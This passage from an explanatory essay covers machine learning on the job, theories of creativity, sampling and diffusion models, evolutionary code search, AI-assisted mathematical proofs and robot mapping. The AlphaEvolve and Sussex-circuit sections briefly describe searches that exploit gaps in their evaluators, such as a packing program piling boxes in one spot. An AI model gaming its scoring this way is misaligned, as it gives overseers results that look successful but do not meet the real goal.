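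The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every criterion, of which there are about 27 on average, and failing one assignment counts as failing all the later ones in that task. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time, independently, would pass 0.99²⁷, or 76%, of the assignments it reached and complete about 47% of all assignments, almost exactly the best system's result. The low score is therefore compatible with very good work that contains occasional mistakes. The score also doesn't show how much the agent learned, because a more able model would do better without learning anything.

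On this evidence, notes and long context do much of what the bookkeeper needs, especially for facts and procedures, but no system has shown that they are enough. How much changing the weights would add depends on what the system has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods and found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, though it could go wrong when rewards were unreliable. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents with saved experience needed fewer lookups. One form of reinforcement learning preserved this benefit and also made the agents inspect and verify their work more. The bookkeeper's habit of checking an odd invoice is more like this learned behavior than like a fact stored in notes.

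Unlike an employee, a machine that learned on the job could be copied. Patel points out that the copies could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, which he thinks might quickly make the model a superintelligence without any better algorithms. Copies can already pool notes, but pooling changes to their weights would be harder because the lessons would interfere with one another. Even in the small SEAL experiment, accuracy fell from 47.0% when the model studied one passage to 43.8% when it studied 200 together.

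## How a machine can produce something new

An AI would need new ideas to design a better successor, and even a perfect memory for past work would not supply them. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gives the usual definition of creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a program that prints twenty random letters has almost certainly printed a string that nobody has seen before. Value is much harder to define, because an idea can be useful, beautiful, funny or merely interesting.

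Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that nobody has had before (H-creative, for "historical"). In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative even though Shakespeare had it first. If a language model made the same comparison, we couldn't be confident that it was being creative, because *Macbeth* was almost certainly in its training data. For a machine that is supposed to speed up research, only H-creative ideas count.

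### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden describes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new things that existing rules allow. Someone who writes a new limerick keeps to the rules of limericks, like a driver who turns off the motorway onto a road that was always on the map.
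- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules. If every organic molecule is an open string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

The boundary between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a small change to a rule allows something that was impossible before. Boden thinks professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their time exploring.

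In 2009 she expected combination to be the hardest of these for computers. A program can easily join two ideas at random, but it needs broad knowledge of the world to tell which pairs are worth keeping. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, used templates and a network of about 30,000 linked entries to make puns such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since learned far more associations from their training text, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

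### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing (1950) thought Lovelace's claim was fair given the evidence she had, but not a proof about all machines. He answered the stronger claim, that a machine can never do anything really new, by saying that people can't be certain of their own originality either. An idea that feels original may have developed from something a teacher taught them. Others say that a machine can never surprise us, but Turing said machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything his instructions implied. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows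 a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Chess is a counterexample, since its rules fit on a page but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Turing's best reply is about machines that learn. He expected the teacher of such a machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, so it is odd to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description well, because engineers write the training program but no one writes the weights. A defender of Lovelace can still object that whatever is in the weights came from human text. That is true, but much of what is in an educated person's head also came from other people.

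### The Lovelace test

Half a century later, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test of whether a machine originates anything, because they thought Turing's imitation game rewarded trickery. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) describes the conditions for passing. The machine must produce an output and be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fault, and its designer must be unable to explain how it produced the output, even with all the knowledge and resources that went into building the machine.

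Whether a neural network passes the test depends almost entirely on what "explain" means. If an account of the training data and the arithmetic is enough, no network can pass, because the designer can in principle trace every multiplication that led to the output. Riedl reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable. If the designer has to give an intelligible reason why the network produced one output rather than another, networks pass far too easily, because engineers usually can't give such a reason even for a dull answer or a wrong sum. A program can also be unpredictable without being creative. Turing had already written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next.

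The result of the test also depends on what people know at the time. If a mathematician finds a formula that predicts a network's pictures, the network no longer passes, even though its pictures haven't changed. By the same logic, a complete theory of Shakespeare's brain would make him less original.

Riedl's replacement does not depend on how the machine works. A human evaluator asks for a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets conditions for it. His example is a love story with an alien abduction and a talking cat that helps the heroine to save the world. A referee can veto requests that an average person could not satisfy. The evaluator adds one condition per round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes with many evaluators. No story program could pass the test in 2014, whereas a present-day chatbot can write the story about the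 cat in seconds. The test has no pass mark, and it measures flexibility better than originality because the work needs only to meet the conditions at an amateur's level.

### Sampling and temperature

The simplest source of novelty in a language model is chance. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

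pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At T = 2 the scores are halved before the same calculation, so the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, with a total of 5.37. Dividing each exponential by its total gives:

| Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
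|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 9% | 19% |

The probability of the least likely token has roughly doubled. As T approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and repeated runs give the same text.

Small amounts of chance add up quickly. If these scores came up at ten positions in a row, the model would choose the top token every time in only 1.7% of runs at T = 1, and in 0.1% at T = 2. Almost everything a model writes at ordinary settings therefore differs from its most predictable text. But temperature never changes how the tokens are ranked by probability, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable whether they are good or bad, so it favors nonsense as well as striking metaphors.

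Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines. One of his examples was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Random guessing avoids getting stuck in a long stretch with no answers, so it works well when there are many answers. But this puzzle has only one, 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. Good new ideas are even rarer, so a random search for them needs some guidance.

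### Ideas that need a plan

Some ideas have to be worked out before the first word is written. Whoever made up the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" needed the punchline before choosing the shoes and the spies. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that next-token training is a poor way to learn this kind of planning.

In one task, a model learns from an invented family tree. Each training example lists two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to produce new, correct trios. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. But during next-token training, the two siblings are already in the input when the model predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and gets no practice at choosing one in advance. It then has to learn which siblings go together pair by pair. With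 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are about 250,000 pairs of siblings to learn, compared with 5,000 links between parent and child.

Nagarajan and colleagues score a model by the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another. If 100 attempts contain 60 copies of training examples, 10 errors and 30 correct new trios, of which 10 are repeats, the score is 20%. They trained a model with 2 billion weights partly to predict all the tokens of an example at once, rather than each token from the ones before it. On this task and a similar one, the model scored nearly five times as high as with next-token training alone, which had led it to copy many training examples.

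They also tried adding randomness to the input, by attaching a meaningless string of characters to the start of each training example and later prompting the model with new strings. The model then gave varied answers even when it always picked the most likely token. Without the strings, this model produced almost nothing original, even when they raised the temperature. They don't know exactly why the strings help, but suggest that an early random choice lets the model settle on one idea instead of keeping many half-formed ones open.

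Nagarajan and colleagues used toy tasks and small models. They expect the gap to narrow with more training data, and they describe the problem as inefficient learning rather than an impossibility. They also didn't test models that reason in writing before they answer. That omission may matter more, because the family task is easy if the parent comes first, and a reasoning model can write down a punchline before it starts on the joke. Nagarajan and colleagues respond that a model can't write out every candidate when there are too many. This is a fair objection to blind trial and error, but a well-trained model doesn't have to try candidates blindly.

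### Recombination in image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to pictures little by little, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

A network that learned this perfectly would never create anything new. At every step, the ideal rule pulls the noisy picture towards all the training pictures at once, each weighted by the probability that the noisy picture began as that one. As the picture gets closer to one of them, the weight of that training picture grows and the pull towards it strengthens, until the process ends in an exact copy. Any originality in these models must therefore come from failing to learn the ideal rule exactly. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out how the models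 depart from that rule.

They studied convolutional networks, which have two restrictions. The change to each pixel depends only on a small window around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Each small patch is therefore pulled towards whichever training patch it most resembles, from any training picture and any position. Neighbouring windows overlap, so nearby patches have to fit together, but distant ones can come from different sources. The result is a new mosaic of training patches.

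Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With a window of three pixels by three, the theory allows any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the same colour as the majority of its window. A broad black stripe on a white background qualifies, because a pixel on the stripe's edge still has six black pixels in its window of nine, but a lone black dot does not. The number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with their size, even though there are only two training pictures.

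Kamb and Ganguli then compared the pictures their formula produced with those that trained networks produced from the same starting noise. The typical match, measured by r² (where 1 is perfect), was about 0.9 or better on four sets of small images. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture becomes a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

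More powerful image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, and the theory fits them less well. For one such network the match was 0.77, still higher than the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic of patches. The theory therefore explains recombination well in simple networks but only partly in the generators people actually use. It also gives a clear case of novelty without much judgement, since a patch only has to look right next to its neighbours.

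### Generating and testing

Search adds the missing judgement by producing many candidates and keeping the good ones. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims wrote a program that displayed twelve images at a time. Sims could not state what made an image good, so a person picked one or two and the program bred variations from them.

Programs can do the picking themselves when success is measurable, but random changes to computer code usually just break it. A language model can suggest changes that are likely to run and may contain a sensible idea. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model in this way to evolve short functions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor that can evolve whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration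 and discovery at scale* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
5. The best correct ones join the database, and the loop goes back to step 2.

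A search that kept only the top-scoring program would soon be full of near-copies of it. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by running separate populations, called islands, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This gives the search time to improve a clumsy program that contains a promising idea.

A search needs far fewer proposals if it can keep partial successes. Suppose a much better solution needs three changes, and each proposal has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making any particular one. Making all three at once would take about a billion proposals on average. If each change raises the score on its own, the search can keep each one as it finds it, and needs fewer than 2,000 proposals on average.

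Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026). Others have built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that much of the method's strength doesn't depend on Google's own models.

The search depends heavily on the evaluator, though. If the evaluator gives no credit until all three changes are in place, the search again needs a billion proposals. If it leaves something out, the search will probably produce a program that exploits the omission. For example, an evaluator for a program that packs boxes into a van might count the boxes without checking whether they overlap, and the winning program would then put them all in the same spot. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used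 AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and ways of scoring that led it to valid solutions. That work may account for much of the originality in such a project.

The search also depends on how quickly candidates can be scored. If scoring takes a second, one computer can test 100,000 candidates in just over a day. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, the same search takes 1,900 years unless many tests run in parallel. In many fields, including history, philosophy and most of the arts, nobody can write a reliable evaluator. People or another language model can grade the candidates, but the search then favours whatever they rate highly, whether or not it is good. Boden recognised this problem before language models existed. She thought it was relatively easy to get a program to transform its images, but hard to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for a program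 to apply them.

### Whether a machine can change the rules

Sceptics say that all of this is at best exploration. Boden's example is BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from the kind of data the original scientists had used. The programs were designed to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden thinks the greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe nature. AlphaEvolve also starts with a problem and a standard of success that somebody else chose. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics are even more restricted. Every finished pixel has the colour of some training pixel, so a network that followed their theory and was trained only on black and white images could not produce grey.

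Sampling from a language model can in principle produce any proposal, including that a carbon chain closes into a ring. But a model trained only on the writing of chemists who believed in open chains would assign that sentence a low probability. A higher sampling temperature would make it more likely, along with countless false sentences. Sims' program shows that radical change is the easier part of producing something new. It could nest one image-making program inside another, and the results often looked nothing like their parents. Boden considers the program almost too transformational, because no style lasted long enough for anyone to explore it.

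An evolutionary search at the University of Sussex accidentally produced a primitive radio receiver. Researchers were using the search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and they tested each design in real hardware. The receiver picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and it worked partly because someone had left a soldering iron plugged in. This result counts against some critics' view that a program can improve an existing sense, such as a light detector, but never acquire a new one, because its programmers have decided what kinds of data it can receive. Boden accepts the receiver as a new sensor but doubts that anyone could produce one on purpose. The circuit had also exploited a gap in the test, which rewarded a signal regardless of its source, so the result can look like cheating or invention, depending on what people wanted.

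Both sides are partly right, because a search can break any rule that its evaluator does not enforce. Kekulé gave up the open chain for a ring, but he still wanted a structure that fitted the chemical evidence. A search scored on that evidence could in principle find the ring too, whereas one scored on agreement with the textbooks would reject it. Neither search could determine that its evaluator was measuring the wrong thing.

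A language model can write a new evaluator like any other program, but something still has to judge whether the new standard is better than the old one. People have the same difficulty. Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. Others later changed their minds about both men, and a machine that proposed a new standard would also have to wait for somebody to accept it.

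## How original machine work has been

The earliest evidence about machines' originality comes from tests that psychologists designed for people. Most of these measure divergent thinking, the ability to give many different answers to one prompt, such as uses for a brick. A quicker test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The version in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) accepts only single English nouns and rules out names and technical terms. Software represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and works out how far apart the words are:

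score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the vectors of two words, and the average is over all pairs of words (45 pairs for ten words). "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so the angle between their vectors is small and the pair adds little to the score, while "cat" and "inflation" add much more.

In the largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. Smaller studies disagree about whether people or models do better, which *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes mainly to differences in method. Many of these studies tested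 ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3 or GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about current models.

A high score also means less than it seems to, because the test rewards novelty regardless of value. As a baseline, *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) used a program that picks random words from a dictionary. The program has no ideas, but most of its words will almost certainly be unrelated. A model's training data may also include descriptions of the test and how to do well on it, whereas most people have to think of a strategy on the spot.

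The test also scores each list separately. GPT-4 put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of people's lists. Any one of GPT-4's lists could look original to someone who had not seen the others.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that this sameness extends to models from different companies. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

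This would matter because millions of people now consult the same few models. Suppose a model knows 20 good names for a café and suggests each equally often. An owner who asks once may get a name she would never have thought of. But if ten owners in the same town each ask once, there is a 93% chance that at least two get the same name. Switching to another company's model would not help if it had learned the same 20. A laboratory that ran a thousand copies of an AI researcher could likewise get many duplicate research ideas.

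Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. When they sorted the metaphors by what each one compared time to, they did not find two clusters. They also object that Jiang and colleagues judged the similarity of answers to the same prompt against a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts. Two people writing about time will sound more alike than one writing about time and one writing about tax law, even if neither has copied anything. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same question, although some remains.

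They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, whereas Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. A café owner could ask for thirty names and reject the obvious ones. Most people probably take the first good answer, so sameness could still be a problem in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, and this is just as uncertain for the newest models of 2026.

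### Research ideas, before and after the work

Si and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which experts judged research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the machine looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, but the experts rated the surviving ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

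Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, assigned at random. Other experts reviewed the finished projects, and their ratings differed from the original ones as follows:

| Rating | Change for machine ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
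| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Machine ideas scored higher than human ideas on effectiveness before anyone tried them (6.00 to 4.83) and lower afterward (4.13 to 4.78). The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the final human lead is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that machine ideas lost their advantage once people tried them, but not that human ideas were better.

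Reviewers have to guess whether an untested idea will work, and they seem to have been too generous to ideas written by machines. Machine reviewers would not be an easy way to avoid this slow procedure. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do.

The machine ideas in those experiments came from a 2024 model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested much newer agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the results.

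The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author who has already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. The failure is still relevant to the argument about self-improvement, because the agents were doing AI research and lacked ideas and judgement more than programming skill.

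### Proofs that software can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reviewer's impression by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. The software does not check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. A claim about pairs of prime numbers might be trivial to prove if somebody forgot to require that the numbers be prime, and the proof would pass. People therefore still have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

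*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI used Lean to build from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Many turned out to be easy once somebody tried them, so Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard.

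Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
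| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or $44,000 per problem solved. Astra could solve two of the problems every time, but 172 attempts at problems outside this table all failed. The test may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean.

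By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's best-known result is its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof gives an example of this, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on it.

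OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its answer. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups the versions of Navier–Stokes that called for a proof and others the versions that called for a disproof. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about frictionless fluids. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of roughly 10,000 agents had the answer 88 hours after the start, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

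The agents therefore supplied the proof, and people chose the problem and decided which early results to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces much of the strategy to two other people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but this required an outside force that was not smooth. OpenAI's agents found a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

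Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that word of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used their own model to finish the work. OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

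The Lean check is good evidence that the result is correct. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem but the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Anyone who studies the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be studying an argument that Lean did not check.

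In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it and that part of the numerical evidence was still unreleased.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant and has not published the list of failures, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked for.

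OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It did so because all three depended on a single sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts still need to read the results without Lean proofs, and one mathematician could not follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

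It is unclear whether people chose all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

Later in October OpenAI announced that a model had proved half of another Millennium problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. OpenAI chose five physicists to check the work. On 10 November they accepted that the Lean code proved the right statement, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends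 techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but nobody had been able to prove it. It concerns the inputs at which a certain function equals zero. If they lie where Riemann expected, the number of primes below any given number differs as little as possible from a known estimate.

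Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense.

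Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written programs checked the proof itself. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities express full confidence that the proof is correct. Five days later, researchers at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It also passed every check, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

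Mathematicians still can't fully explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with help from three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen claims in ordinary mathematical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

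### An enzyme system

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to work out what a machine contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people chose the subject and supplied some of the evidence, so Claude's share depends on how much they had already worked out. Lean can't establish whether the enzymes behave as described or which ideas were Claude's. The first requires tests by other laboratories, and the second requires a record of what the scientists told Claude.

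### Is it only recombination?

A sceptic can say that these systems were trained on most of published mathematics and merely combine old techniques. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs give this some support, since both complete programmes that people had begun. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, thinks no comparable earlier work exists for its unsolved half, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

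Human mathematicians also build on other people's techniques. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa just as OpenAI's agents did, and nobody would call their work unoriginal for that reason. Combining known ideas can also be very hard. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa invented the method for making a fluid blow up, but they had not found a way to do it with a smooth force. Witten believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the first half of the Yang–Mills problem by the 1990s, which suggests that the proof mostly needed more work of a kind people already knew how to do. Even so, nobody had finished that work in forty years.

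The charge of "recombination" is therefore too broad to tell us much about originality. A better test is how far a machine's contribution departs from what people were already trying. In his 2021 thesis, Martínez-Zoroa abandoned the computer-assisted methods that dominated his field and developed a different approach. Neither the Navier–Stokes nor the Yang–Mills proof shows a machine doing something like that. The Riemann proof might, since people had failed for so long with the methods they had. After its release, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Nobody can judge the proof's originality until mathematicians have worked out which of its ideas are new.

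The choice of questions could be just as important. Roitblat argued that people do most of the work by deciding what to solve, and they chose Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis long ago. If OpenAI's model did pose some of its own problems in October, and experts find them worthwhile, it did part of the work that Roitblat attributes to people. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing its prompts.

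## How machines find their way

A robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward has to keep track of its position the whole way, unlike a machine that proves theorems. Engineers usually divide the robot's task into five parts: sensing its surroundings, estimating its own position, building a map, planning a route, and correcting its course when it strays or the way is blocked.

### Drift, and how a familiar place corrects it

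Wheel sensors count rotations, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning. A robot can add up these movements to estimate how far it has come and in which direction, a method sailors call dead reckoning. It needs no map, but small errors build up. A robot whose heading is wrong by 1 degree will be about 1.75 m off its line after 100 m, enough to miss a doorway. In practice the heading error tends to grow. If it is 1 degree for the first 10 m, 2 degrees for the next 10 m and so on, the robot will be about 9.6 m off its line after 100 m.

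More dead reckoning can't fix this, and GPS is little use indoors, so the robot has to observe its surroundings with cameras or with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) describes how a robot can "reset" its error by returning to a place it already knows, which roboticists call loop closure. Suppose the robot measures 50.0 m down a corridor and 48.8 m back, then recognises the pharmacy door it started from. The two measurements should be equal, so if both are equally reliable, the best estimate of the corridor's length is their average, 49.4 m. Everything the robot mapped at the far end then moves 0.6 m closer on its map.

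Recognising the door is the hard part. As *A Review on Visual-SLAM* (2022) points out, the robot's estimate of its position may be badly wrong by then, so it is a poor guide to which places to compare. Hospitals also have many corridors that look the same, and a false match would make the map show two different wings as one. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) describes the usual approach, in which one part of the software proposes matches and another rejects those that don't fit the rest of the evidence.

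### Estimating the path and the map together

A robot in an unknown building needs a map to work out where it is, and needs to know where it is to draw the map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates both at once. It looks for the path and map that are most probable given everything the robot has measured:

P(x₀ … xₜ, m | u₁ … uₜ, z₁ … zₜ)

Here x₀ to xₜ are the robot's positions and headings over time, m is the map, the u's are the measured movements and the z's are the observations of the surroundings. Under the usual assumptions, this probability is proportional to a product of simpler ones:

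P(x₀) × Πₖ P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, uₖ) × Πₖ P(zₖ | xₖ, m)

The first factor covers prior information about the robot's starting point. The second lowers the score of any path that conflicts with the measured movements, such as one where the robot moves 3 m when its wheels measured 1 m. The last lowers the score of any combination of path and map that conflicts with the observations, such as one that puts a wall 2 m ahead of the robot when the lidar measured 5 m.

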